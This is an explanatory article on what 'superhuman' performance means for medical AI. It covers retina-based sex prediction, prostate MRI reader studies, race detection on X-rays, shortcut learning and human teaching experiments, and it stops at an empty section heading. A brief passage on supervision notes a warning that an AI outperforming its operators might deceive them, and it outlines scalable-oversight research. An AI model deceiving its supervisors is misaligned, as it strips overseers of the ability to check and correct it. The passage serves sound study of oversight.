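# Superhuman on Tasks No One Practices Versus Superhuman on Experts' Own Work: The Evidence from Medical AI

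## Two different meanings of "superhuman"

Medical artificial intelligence is software that learns from past cases to predict something about a new one. Developers collect scans, photographs or written records with known answers, adjust a model until its outputs match those answers, then test it on new cases. Some of these models score higher than people do and are usually called "superhuman". The word can mean either that a model predicts something no clinician ever learned to predict, or that it outperforms specialists at a diagnosis they make in their daily work.

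Telling a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, is a result of the first kind. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on images from 284,335 patients and reached 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eye doctors study such photographs for signs of disease and have no reason to use them to tell a patient's sex. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) built another model for the same purpose and wrote, in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, that retina specialists "cannot readily perform this task". This kind of result would support the claim that a model can get information from an image that clinicians do not.

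Finding prostate cancer on a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, by contrast, is part of radiologists' regular work. In PI-CAI, an international study that compared AI with radiologists on this task, the best AI scored 0.91 on the same scale and the pooled radiologists scored 0.86, according to *Modern integrative prostate cancer diagnostics*. Radboudumc, a Dutch university hospital, announced the result under the title *AI better detects prostate cancer on MRI than radiologists*, a claim that the model does the specialists' own job better than they do.

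The two scores have different baselines, so the higher 0.97 does not show a more superhuman result than the 0.91. Poplin and colleagues compared the 0.97 with 0.50, the score of a coin toss, because there was no established baseline for predictions of this sort, and they tested no clinician on predicting sex. The 0.91 is compared with people's score. Neither result implies the other. A model that predicts sex from the retina may be worse than a junior doctor at finding eye disease, and a model that beats radiologists may rely on the same signs they look for, only more consistently.

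### Practiced and unpracticed tasks

Here, a task is *unpracticed* if people neither make the prediction in their work nor receive training or feedback on it, and *practiced* if experts train for it and do it routinely. Many tasks fall between the two. A radiologist who reads prostate scans is trained and does it routinely, but gets incomplete feedback. Biopsies tend to follow suspicious scans, so the radiologist may never learn that a patient whose scan looked clear had cancer. An eye doctor has seen many retinas and generally knows each patient's sex, but nobody has asked the doctor to guess sex from the retina and then corrected the guess. Whether a task is practiced also depends on the information used to make the prediction. Doctors routinely estimate the risk of heart disease from age, blood pressure and cholesterol, but estimating it from a retinal photograph alone is a different and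 much less familiar task.

People who stage contests between humans and game-playing programs have met the same difficulty. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) list factors that can make such a contest unfair, including differences in experience (how long each side has played, under what conditions, and whether it has played closely related games) and in knowledge, such as access to the same opening books. They treat each factor as a continuum and doubt that any contest between a person and a machine can be fair on all counts.

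In the retina study, the network of Poplin and colleagues learned from about 1.78 million photographs labeled with the patient's sex, while eye doctors have had no comparable training. The network's lead over eye doctors therefore reflects a difference in practice as well as ability. Separating the two would require teaching people the task and testing them again.

### Where the correct answer comes from

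Any score depends on a *reference standard*, which is whatever a study treats as the correct answer. A *recorded label* comes from a source other than an expert's reading of the image or case, for instance registered sex, a biopsy or a later outcome. A *panel label* is the agreed or adjudicated opinion of experts. Korot and colleagues used both. They took each person's sex from the records of UK Biobank, a large British health study, but whether a photograph was clear enough to use was a matter for two retina specialists, who settled most of their disagreements by talking them over. (On 122 images they could not agree, and an algorithm decided.)

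| | Recorded label | Panel label |
|---|---|---|
| **Practiced task** | Finding prostate cancer on an MRI scan, checked against a biopsy | Judging whether a retinal photograph is clear enough to use, checked against the agreed view of two specialists |
| **Unpracticed task** | Telling sex from a retinal photograph, checked against registered sex | Guessing age from a retinal photograph, checked against the agreed guess of several eye doctors |

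The example at the bottom right is invented. Researchers have little reason to run such a study, because agreement among doctors is weak evidence of the right answer to a question none of them has learned to answer, and the date of birth is already on file.

When a panel defines the truth, a model that is right where the panel is wrong is marked wrong, so a study can show at most that the model agrees with the panel more often than a single expert does. With a recorded label, such as a biopsy result, a study can show that a model was right where every expert was wrong. Strong versions of either claim therefore need recorded labels.

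Recorded labels also have faults. In *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a test of one product on 252 patients from six sites, the researchers assumed that patients with a negative MRI and no biopsy were free of cancer. That is reasonable, and about 90% of those patients also had a reassuring blood-test measure. But it means the study scored radiologists partly against radiologists' own readings. If a radiologist missed a cancer and the software flagged it, the study could count the radiologist as correct and the software as raising a false alarm. Registered sex is a more reliable label, but Korot and colleagues found one test image where it differed from genetic sex. Their model's answer matched the genetic sex and was counted as an error.

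### How the scores work

Suppose nine patients have a scan. Four have cancer, and a model gives them suspicion scores of 9, 8, 6 and 3 out of 10. The other five are healthy and get 7, 5, 4, 2 and 1.

To act on these numbers, someone has to pick a cut-off. If 6 or more counts as positive, the model catches three of the four cancers and clears four of the five healthy patients. The share of sick patients it catches is its *sensitivity*, here 75%, and the share of healthy patients it clears is its *specificity*, here 80%. With a cut-off of 3, the same model catches all four cancers but clears only two healthy patients, so sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity drops to 40%.

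The *AUC*, the scale behind the 0.97 and the 0.91 above, does away with the cut-off. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Four sick and five healthy patients make 20 pairs, and in 16 of them the sick patient has the higher score, which gives an AUC of 16/20, or 0.80. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off.)

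A model and a doctor can have similar AUCs but behave differently. *Artificial intelligence in prostate MRI* covers 959 patients, 830 of whom had significant cancer on biopsy. Radiologists had a sensitivity of 96.0% and a specificity of 20.9%, compared with 91.3% and 37.2% for the software. The software therefore missed about 39 more cancers and raised about 21 fewer false alarms. The two AUCs, 0.763 and 0.739, did not differ significantly. Which reader did better depends on how many needless biopsies one would accept to avoid a missed cancer, and a score can't be used to determine that. Studies usually get around this problem by holding either sensitivity or specificity fixed and comparing the other. In PI-CAI, with specificity matched at 57.7%, the AI found 6.8% more of the significant cancers than the radiologists did.

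### Better than whom?

"Superhuman" also doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform. The newsletter One Useful Thing gives "better than most humans" as one possible meaning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reserves "superintelligence" for a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. The same paper describes current models as already superhuman in many respects, so it sets a much lower bar for "superhuman" than for "superintelligence".

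Four comparisons matter for medical AI, and each needs its own *human baseline*, which is people's measured score on the same task and cases as the model.

To show that a model beats the average person, researchers need a broad sample of people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative group of adults with at least a secondary education, given the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. This is a very low bar for most diagnoses, because the average adult has never read an MRI scan. On a task no one practices, however, average adults may do no worse than doctors.

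Showing that a model beats the average expert requires a *reader study*, an experiment in which clinicians and the model judge the same set of cases. The result depends on which clinicians take part, because a model that beats a mixed group of general radiologists may still do worse than specialists who read almost nothing but prostate scans.

It is hard to establish that an AI system beats the best expert. Burnell and colleagues point out that it is difficult to put a margin of error on the maximum of a sample. The top reader among fifty was partly lucky with the particular cases, so that reader's score is too high a benchmark. It could also be too low, because the sample probably doesn't include the best reader in the world.

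A panel is different again, because experts who confer or vote can correct one another. Two prostate studies hint that the result depends on which experts the AI is compared with. In the six-site study, the software scored 0.91, below the 0.95 of radiologists who had worked with the support of a multidisciplinary team. In PI-CAI, the best AI also scored 0.91, but the radiologists scored 0.86. These results aren't directly comparable, because the software and patients differed and the answer key in the six-site study favored the radiologists.

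One widely used definition combines the two claims. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, grade AI systems by the percentage of skilled adults they outperform, and call a system superhuman if it outperforms all humans. They add that a task unlike any human skill qualifies by definition, since people cannot do it at all. On a task that experts practice, a system must therefore outperform those experts to earn the top grade. But when no one practices the task, there are no skilled adults to compare the system with, and it could earn that grade without any human being tested. That would leave open whether people *cannot* do the task or have just never done it, which is the interesting question when a model identifies a person's sex from a retinal image.

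Language research shows that a loose human baseline can be badly misleading. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) re-examined the human scores that language models had reportedly surpassed on tests of natural language understanding (NLU). Machines had to beat Garry Kasparov at chess and two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but language models were often compared with crowdworkers. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks, the best systems outscored people on six. But on most of the tasks, people had answered only a small sample of the questions, in one case 3% of the test, while the systems answered all of them. Some human scores were averages and others were majority votes. One task paid workers $3.60 an hour. In a separate reading test, SQuAD1.1, the human score came from marking one worker's answer against other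 workers' answers, which measures agreement more than skill. Some of the official answers were also wrong, and a model can still match them by picking up quirks in the data that don't help a careful person.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that the evidence neither supported calling those systems superhuman nor showed that people were better. Language models have since improved so much that the verdict on the 2023 systems is of historical interest. But the faults in the human scores would undermine a comparison with any model, and similar problems can arise in medicine. A radiologist reading for a study, with no patient waiting, may work differently from one on duty. Declerck and colleagues recommend training and motivating the human participants properly, saying who they were, and publishing each person's answers so that others can compute the best score as well as the average. *STREAM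 (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, similarly calls for reporting the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they had. Under the standard, developers who have no human baseline should explain why a comparison with people would be inappropriate or infeasible.

Even a sound average can hide failures on particular kinds of cases. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, asks what to make of a chess program that defeats a world champion and then loses to an amateur. A diagnostic model could similarly beat specialists over a whole test set but fail on a group of patients whom any of those specialists would have diagnosed correctly.

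### The supervision question

A radiologist who checks a model's readings is a useful safeguard while the radiologist is the better reader. Once the model is more accurate, most of their disagreements will be the radiologist's mistakes, and overruling the model every time would make the results worse. The supervisor then needs another way to tell good output from bad. Morris and colleagues also warn that an AI able to outperform its operators across many tasks might deceive them. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to help people supervise AI on work they cannot fully judge themselves. In related experiments on *weak-to-strong generalization*, researchers train a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels and measure how far the model surpasses the supervisor.

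## What models predict from images that clinicians do not read

The best-known result on an unpracticed task is the retina study by Poplin and colleagues at Google, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018. Medical records often lack some of the facts doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease. In one American heart registry, fewer than 30% of patients had all of them recorded. A retinal photograph is quick and cheap and requires no blood sample, so the researchers asked how much of this information a network could get from one.

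The researchers trained on photographs of 48,101 people from UK Biobank, most of them white and fairly healthy, and all photographed with one model of camera. They also used photographs of 236,234 people from EyePACS, a US-based service that screens patients for diabetic eye disease. Most of these patients were Hispanic, and their clinics used several makes of camera. The researchers set aside a further 12,026 people from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS for testing.

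The network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns the pixels of a photograph into a prediction. It had 22 million adjustable numbers, which started at random values and changed slightly after each training photograph to reduce the error. Nobody told the network which parts of the eye matter. The researchers stopped training once the score on a separate batch of photographs no longer improved, which guards against a network that has merely memorized its examples. They then averaged the predictions of ten networks trained on the same data. On the UK Biobank test group, the results were:

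| Predicted from the photograph | Network | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoking (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age (average error in years) | 3.26 | 7.06 |
| Systolic blood pressure (average error in mmHg) | 11.35 | 14.57 |
| Body mass index (average error) | 3.29 | 3.62 |

For age, blood pressure and body mass index, the baseline is the error from predicting the average value for everyone. The network did much better than this baseline for age, moderately better for blood pressure and only slightly better for body mass index. Its blood pressure predictions leveled off above about 150 mmHg, so they could not separate high readings from very high ones. On the EyePACS patients, the network again scored 0.97 for sex, and its average error on age was 3.42 years.

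None of these baselines is a human score. Eye doctors took part only afterwards, when three of them looked at heatmaps, which are copies of the photographs with color over the regions that most influenced a prediction. The doctors saw 100 maps for each trait, without knowing which trait it was, and marked the parts of the eye that the color covered. For sex, they marked the optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) in 78% of maps and the blood vessels in 71%. For body mass index, 99% of the maps highlighted no particular part of the eye. These maps are only indirect evidence about the network that scored 0.97, because the researchers made them with smaller, weaker networks trained for the purpose.

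### The same prediction in other eyes

Both test groups came from programs that had also supplied training photographs, so the 0.97 doesn't measure how well the network would do at a hospital that had supplied none.

Korot and colleagues did run that kind of test on their own model. They are clinicians, and they built it without writing code, using a Google service that designs and tunes a network automatically. On later UK Biobank participants it had an AUC of 0.93 and named the correct sex for 86.5% of photographs. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%. (Answering "female" every time would have been right for 54% of them.)

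In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) used almost every photograph on file at the university eye clinic in Bern. The 135,667 images varied in quality and came from patients with all sorts of eye disease. Predicting sex from these photographs gave an AUC of 0.80. Results were better with optical coherence tomography, which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. The AUC was 0.90 with a full set of 49 slices, and 0.95 when every slice looked healthy.

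*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used data from a population study of Malay, Chinese and Indian adults in Singapore. Its model scored 0.94 per person and 0.87 per photograph at predicting gender.

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) tested the hardest version of the task, predicting sex from photographs of diseased retinas, in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. All their patients had diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina. The researchers matched men and women on age, ethnicity, severity of disease and long-term blood sugar, so that a network could not infer sex from differences in these. The matching was only approximate, with 240 photographs of white men and 136 of white women. One network scored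 0.72, and another, first trained to predict sex from healthy eyes, scored 0.75.

| Study | Training photographs | Tested on | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | UK volunteers and US diabetes-screening patients | 0.97 in both groups |
| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | UK volunteers | 0.93 |
| Betzler and colleagues | 137,511 | Singapore adults aged 40 and over | 0.94 per person, 0.87 per photograph |
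| Munk and colleagues | 102,720 | Swiss hospital patients with any eye disease | 0.80 |
| Delavari and colleagues | 2,071 | Patients with diabetic retinopathy, sexes matched | 0.72 and 0.75 |

### Why the scores fall

The table suggests that the number of training photographs matters a lot. Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from small data*, scored no higher than 0.72 with about 2,500 photographs, roughly a thousandth of what Google had. But a model trained on more photographs doesn't always score higher. Delavari and colleagues list two models by Berk and colleagues, one trained on 2,170 photographs that scored 0.60 and one trained on 1,746 that scored 0.71. The two sets of photographs came from different sources.

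Disease seems to matter more than the camera, at least in the London test. Moorfields used a newer camera than UK Biobank, and 43% of its photographs showed damage at the fovea, the small pit at the center of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. Korot and colleagues scored these photographs separately. Their model was right for 85.4% of eyes with a healthy fovea, barely below its 86.5% at home, and for 69.4% of eyes with a damaged one. So the new hospital and camera together cost about one percentage point, and damaged foveas account for nearly all the rest of the fall. (The groups were small, 144 and 108 photographs, so the split is approximate.)

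A second cause is which parts of the eye the photograph shows. Munk and colleagues checked 260 of their model's predictions by hand. The model was right 145 times and wrong 61 times when the optic disc and the macula, the central area around the fovea, were both clearly visible, but right 25 times and wrong 29 times, no better than guessing, when they were not visible. In Betzler and colleagues' study, the AUC dropped to 0.69 on the 649 test photographs that did not show the optic disc. This problem affected Google's network less, because its photographs were centered on the back of the eye.

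Scores also vary with the age and ethnicity of the people photographed. In Singapore the model scored 0.96 for people under 65 and 0.90 for older people, and the Swiss model also did worse for people over 60. On photographs centered on the optic disc, the Singapore model scored 0.91 for Malay and Chinese participants and 0.88 for Indian participants. Indian eyes made up a third of the examinations, so a shortage of them in training can't explain the lower score.

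Finally, some of the gaps come from whether researchers score single photographs or whole examinations. The Singapore test set had about ten photographs per examination, and combining them presumably lets errors on single photographs cancel. The Swiss 0.80 is per photograph, so the fair comparison is with Singapore's per-photograph figure of 0.87.

None of this casts much doubt on the basic result that retinal photographs carry information about sex, which teams in several countries have found. The scores fall most where disease or framing hides the central structures of the eye, as one would expect if the information is in the anatomy. The figure of 0.97 doesn't apply elsewhere, because it is specific to one very large training set and two groups of patients.

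### Race from X-rays

X-rays are a less settled case. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used three large American collections of chest X-rays to train and test networks that predicted whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The networks scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the collection they were trained on, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other two. Other networks could tell Black from White patients on chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

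The researchers treat race as a social and legal category, based on how people see themselves and how others see them, and distinguish it from genetic ancestry. Radiologists know of no sign on a chest X-ray that reveals a patient's race. The networks may have been picking up a confounder, meaning something else that differs between the groups and shows in the image.

To look for a confounder, Gichoya and colleagues first tried to predict race from the suspected confounders without any image. Body mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density with age gave 0.61, and the list of diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, while the image networks exceeded 0.95.

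The researchers also altered the X-rays to see what would stop the networks from detecting race. Black people have denser bones on average, so the researchers capped the brightness of the image to remove that information, but the networks still had AUCs of 0.96 and 0.94 for Black patients. Performance also held up when they filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine texture, until radiologists could not tell that the picture was an X-ray. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. The information about race was also spread across the image. In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) cut the X-rays into nine squares and trained a network on one square at a time. Any square from the top row gave an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 for telling White patients from the rest, and the bottom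 middle square gave 0.60.

When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on a dataset in which disease was equally distributed, the AUC fell to 0.75, which fits poorly with the conclusion that disease plays no part. Some of the fall may be due to a smaller dataset, since balancing usually means discarding images. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues had also reached only 0.66 for race, on 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the training method explains that low result, but they could not check because they had no access to those X-rays.

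The networks can also learn about race without being trained to predict it. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to find disease, left what it had learned unchanged, and trained a new final step to predict race. The resulting model scored 0.86 for Black patients.

These tests handle recorded confounders well but are weaker against unrecorded differences, such as how a technician positioned the patient or set the exposure. Gichoya and colleagues partly address this. In two of the collections, all patients went through the same sites and procedures, and networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment could still predict race. But staff at one hospital, using one machine, can make different choices for different patients.

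### Beer, beans and knees

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts a dataset's labels for reasons unrelated to what the model is said to detect. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on finding shortcuts, mentions the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A model can score well on detecting collapsed lungs by detecting drains instead, but it would then miss untreated patients, who most need to be found.

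In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling set out to show how easily this happens. They trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, using knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US government-funded study (Dartmouth Health, *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*). They used more than 25,000 X-rays (Popular Science, *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*). The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans (quoted from the paper in Medical Independent, 2025).

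To explain these predictions, the researchers point to differences in X-ray equipment and between clinical sites, rather than any effect of beans on the knee. Such differences can be enough to produce a fairly high AUC. Suppose two clinics of equal size use different X-ray machines, and 70% of patients at the first avoid beer, compared with 30% at the second. A network that uses only the identity of the machine gives every patient at the first clinic the same high score and every patient at the second the same low score. If one abstainer and one drinker are chosen at random, the chance that the abstainer comes from the first clinic and the drinker from the second is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The chance that both come from the same clinic is 0.42, and half of those ties count as correct. The AUC is therefore 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70, although the network uses no information from the knee itself.

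The shortcuts were also hard to remove, and Dartmouth Health describes the attempts as only marginally successful. When the researchers stopped a network from using one feature, it would start using another that it had not used before. Networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Heatmaps did not expose the problem. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a later discussion of the experiment, calls the heatmaps for the bean predictions spurious. A second paper, *Mask of Truth*, says that a model analyzing photographs of the eye may focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature there.

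This weakens the heatmap evidence that retinal networks use the optic disc to predict sex. The photographs without a visible disc are better evidence, because they show what happens to the score when the disc is missing.

A model is also much less likely to rely on differences in equipment when it predicts sex than when it predicts beer drinking. Clinics would have to photograph men's and women's eyes differently, and UK Biobank used one camera model for everyone. Predictions of race are more vulnerable to this kind of shortcut, because race in the United States is associated with where people get their care and how sick they are when they arrive.

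### What the signal might be

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried to find out what the networks use. They trained one network on a task such as predicting sex from images of the retina, then trained a second to produce realistic images that the first would classify in the same way as the originals. They adjusted one property of these images at a time to find the properties that changed the prediction most. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists looked at the altered images and suggested explanations.

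One candidate cue for sex was how clearly the vessels of the choroid, the layer behind the retina, show through. This difference had not been reported before, although it could be peculiar to the UK Biobank photographs. The Swiss team's heatmaps of cross-sectional scans also highlighted the choroid, and Munk and colleagues cite evidence that men have a thicker choroid and a smaller fovea. For race on chest X-rays, the candidates included the position of the collarbones, the appearance of the bones and upper lungs, and the mix of front-to-back and back-to-front views. Staff choose the view partly by whether a patient can stand, so the mix of views could have little to do with the body itself. The method also showed that a network predicting low hemoglobin from photographs of the outside of the eye was responding to eye makeup, a shortcut that presumably worked because women more often wear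 makeup and more often have low hemoglobin.

Lang and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses, but other studies also suggest that models predict race largely from something other than the organ being imaged. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted age and sex from heart ultrasound videos across institutions. Models for race were less accurate, did not carry over well, and seemed to work by predicting known confounders. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025), networks distinguished Black from White patients on heart MRI scans with very high accuracy, and did almost as well after the researchers removed the heart from the images. Cropping tightly around the heart reduced accuracy more. Much of the signal seemed to come from fat under the skin and image artefacts.

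A 2024 paper by Lotter in *Nature Communications* found that part of the signal models use to predict race from chest X-rays comes from the way staff take the images. *RadDiff* (2026), which presents a tool that describes the differences between two sets of scans in words, goes further and attributes race prediction largely to non-biological confounders. That seems too strong for the evidence. *RadDiff* compared X-rays that one network had confidently labeled White or Asian, and found that reports of normal results were more common in one group than the other. This doesn't establish that the network relied on that difference. Image acquisition clearly contributes to race prediction, but how much is uncertain.

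Gichoya and colleagues doubted that the signal for race could be suppressed, since no reasonable amount of blurring or noise had worked. But in *Drop the shortcuts* (2024), researchers reduced the networks' detection of race by altering images during both training and testing, which also made their diagnoses fairer across groups.

An image can contain information about a patient regardless of where the signal comes from, so if exposure settings reveal a patient's race, the X-ray file contains information about race. The source does matter for any larger claim about what the network has learned. A network that uses exposure settings has learned something about a hospital, while one that uses the choroid to predict sex may have detected a difference between men's and women's eyes that no one had described.

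### The people nobody tested

None of the retinal and X-ray studies above measured how well humans make the same predictions. Gichoya and colleagues describe the idea that X-rays don't reveal race as a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists", but they did not test radiologists on the task. Their preprint calls the task "not possible for human experts", while the published paper says more cautiously that it is "generally not understood to be possible". The evidence supports the published wording because it describes only what radiologists believe.

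People might also be able to do better than chance. A Japanese study by Yamashita and colleagues, cited by Korot and colleagues, predicted sex from features that a person can define and measure, such as the angles of the retinal vessels, and reached an AUC of 0.78 with 111 photographs. Korot and colleagues take this as a sign that such features are limited compared with deep learning, but their own network learned from 173,819 photographs, and the networks that learned from about 2,000 mostly did worse than 0.78. The comparison is rough because the Japanese participants were about 26 years old on average, and sex seems to be easier to predict from younger eyes. Still, part of the signal appears to be in features that people could learn to look for.

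A high score on an unpracticed task, checked against a recorded label, is good evidence that the image contains the information and that a model can extract it. Testing whether people could learn to do the same takes a different experiment, which researchers have since run for predicting sex from retinal images. Such tasks don't test clinical judgment. Korot and colleagues say that this prediction has no inherent clinical utility, and their model did worst on eyes with a damaged fovea, which are the eyes that most need a specialist.

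## How people do when tested on and taught the same task

Two research teams have tested people on telling someone's sex from a retinal photograph and taught them how to do it. A team in Vancouver tested people before and after a short lesson. The other team ran an online quiz that opened with a tutorial.

### Getting a lesson out of a network

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), a team in Vancouver, first used a network to find something to teach people. They trained it to predict sex from 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes, leaving out diseased ones so that it could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. On new photographs, its AUC was 0.66 for a public collection and 0.73 for Vancouver General Hospital.

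Delavari and colleagues next looked for the features the network was using. Heatmaps highlighted the optic disc and the blood vessels, but heatmaps show only which areas matter, so the researchers also used software to alter photographs until the network rated them as more strongly male or female. The optic disc became sharper in the male versions and faded in the female ones. The male versions also gained thick, tube-like shapes resembling vessels. Different people can see different things in such pictures, so the researchers used them only as a source of ideas. They listed 14 possible, measurable differences between men's and women's eyes.

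Nine of the 14 differences were statistically significant on 100 photographs not used to build the network. The researchers then measured those nine on another 400 photographs and confirmed five of them. Men's retinas had greater total vessel length, more branches, more points where vessels meet or end, more vessel coverage in the upper quarter on the temple side, and a darker ring around the optic disc.

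All five differences are small. The number of branches differed by 1.07 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary) in the first set of photographs but only 0.27 in the second. Such a drop is common when researchers pick the largest differences out of a small sample, which is why they check those differences on new photographs.

### Fifteen minutes of teaching

The team then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 novices with no experience of retinal photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a man's eye and a woman's, and picked the man's. They could take as long as they liked and got no feedback. Next, they had a lesson of about 15 minutes, with a short illustrated presentation of the differences and 50 practice pairs with the correct answers. Everyone then judged another 100 pairs without feedback.

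Before the lesson, the ophthalmologists got 51.6% correct and the novices 52.0%, neither significantly better than guessing. After it, they got 65.9% and 66.2%. The retinal studies in the previous section had no such human baseline. The scores from before the lesson support the belief that eye doctors can't do the task untaught. In their 2025 paper on diabetic eyes, Delavari and colleagues still describe sex as undetectable by ophthalmologists above chance, but that is true only of ophthalmologists who have not had the lesson.

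No group repeated the test without a lesson, so familiarity with the test could explain part of the gain. It is unlikely to explain much, because people could not find out which of their first 100 answers were right.

During practice, the ophthalmologists scored 74% and the novices 80%, both higher than their scores on the final test. The practice pairs may have been easier, or some of the learning may have faded once the feedback stopped.

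After the lesson, people's scores were also very similar. Their standard deviation was about 4 percentage points, less than the nearly 5 points that luck alone would produce over 100 pairs. A separate test of how well people recognize unfamiliar objects didn't predict who improved. This suggests that something common to everyone, such as the content of the lesson, limited their scores.

Years of examining retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage at telling sex from the retina, before or after the lesson, so a network that beats them at this task has beaten people who are effectively laypeople at it. Expertise did help with a task closer to medical practice, judging thyroid nodules (lumps in a gland in the neck). In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 inexperienced readers studied 3,000 cases. Afterwards, the radiology residents among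 them had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for readers from other departments.

### An online quiz

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) published the quiz in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, a letter responding to the Japanese study of measurable retinal features. They trained a network on 70% of the retinal photographs in UK Biobank, and it identified sex correctly in 82.9% of the test photographs. To find out which parts of the eye the network relied on, they covered one small area at a time with a gray square and recorded how the prediction changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of the 120 photographs they examined this way.

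Some of the researchers' ideas about what the network was detecting failed. Women usually have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a pattern in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have a single X, so they can't have that pattern, but the network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from such people as female. The researchers also marked the optic disc and the fovea by hand on 15,000 photographs, and found that neither their size nor the distance between them separated the sexes well. In the end, they mainly taught people to look at an angle between veins on the nose side of the optic disc, which tends to be narrower in women.

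After the tutorial, players judged 50 photographs with feedback and then 50 without. The letter reports 210 players, but also gives 30 ophthalmologists and 190 others, which adds up to 220, so one of these numbers must be wrong. The average score was 54%, slightly but significantly better than guessing. Combining the players' answers gave 58%. Ophthalmologists again did no better than the other players.

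The top players scored around 70%, but this is no evidence that they have a talent for the task. If 210 people each have a 54% chance of being right on each of 50 photographs, the luckiest should score about 73%. More practice may have helped, since Dieck and colleagues report that people who took the quiz several times did especially well, though those people may also have been the most motivated.

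### Putting the scores on one scale

The 54% from the quiz and the 66% from Vancouver are not directly comparable, because choosing between two photographs is easier than judging one. AUC can serve as a common scale.

In the Vancouver test, people pick the man's eye from a random pair of pictures. The AUC is based on the same comparison, so the percentage correct is the AUC, provided the person doesn't favor the left or the right picture.

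The quiz showed one photograph at a time, so the conversion needs some assumptions. Suppose each photograph gives the viewer an impression of how male the eye looks, and these impressions form one bell curve for men's eyes and another of the same width for women's. Let d′ (read "d-prime") be the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations.

With equal numbers of men and women, the best strategy is to answer "man" whenever the impression is above the midpoint between the centers. Each center is d′/2 from the midpoint, so the share of correct answers is Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below a point x standard deviations above its center.

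When shown a pair, the viewer is right if the man's eye gives the stronger impression. The two impressions differ by d′ on average. Because both vary, their difference varies √2 times as much as either one alone. The share of correct choices, which is also the AUC, is therefore Φ(d′/√2).

For the average quiz player, Φ(d′/2) = 0.54, so d′ is 0.20 and the AUC is Φ(0.20/√2), or 0.56. For the network, an accuracy of 82.9% gives a d′ of 1.90 and an AUC of 0.91.

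| Who took the test | Reported score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before the lesson | 51.6% of pairs | 0.52 |
| Novices before the lesson | 52.0% of pairs | 0.52 |
| Ophthalmologists after the lesson | 65.9% of pairs | 0.66 |
| Novices after the lesson | 66.2% of pairs | 0.66 |
| Network of Delavari and colleagues | AUC | 0.66 and 0.73 |
| Average quiz player | 54% of photographs | 0.56 |
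| Quiz players' combined answers | 58% of photographs | 0.61 |
| Network of Dieck and colleagues | 82.9% of photographs | 0.91 |

Korot and colleagues published both the AUC and the accuracy of their model, so the formula can be checked against it. An AUC of 0.93 should correspond to an accuracy of about 85%, and the actual accuracy was 86.5%. The formula is less certain for people, because a player who leans toward answering "woman" loses accuracy without being any worse at telling the photographs apart. The true AUC of the quiz players could therefore be somewhat higher than 0.56.

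People who had been taught still did better in Vancouver than in the quiz. The Vancouver lesson covered more differences, including brightness around the optic disc, and the Vancouver photographs came only from healthy eyes. Dieck and colleagues had processed their photographs, which evened out the color.

### How much of the lead was practice

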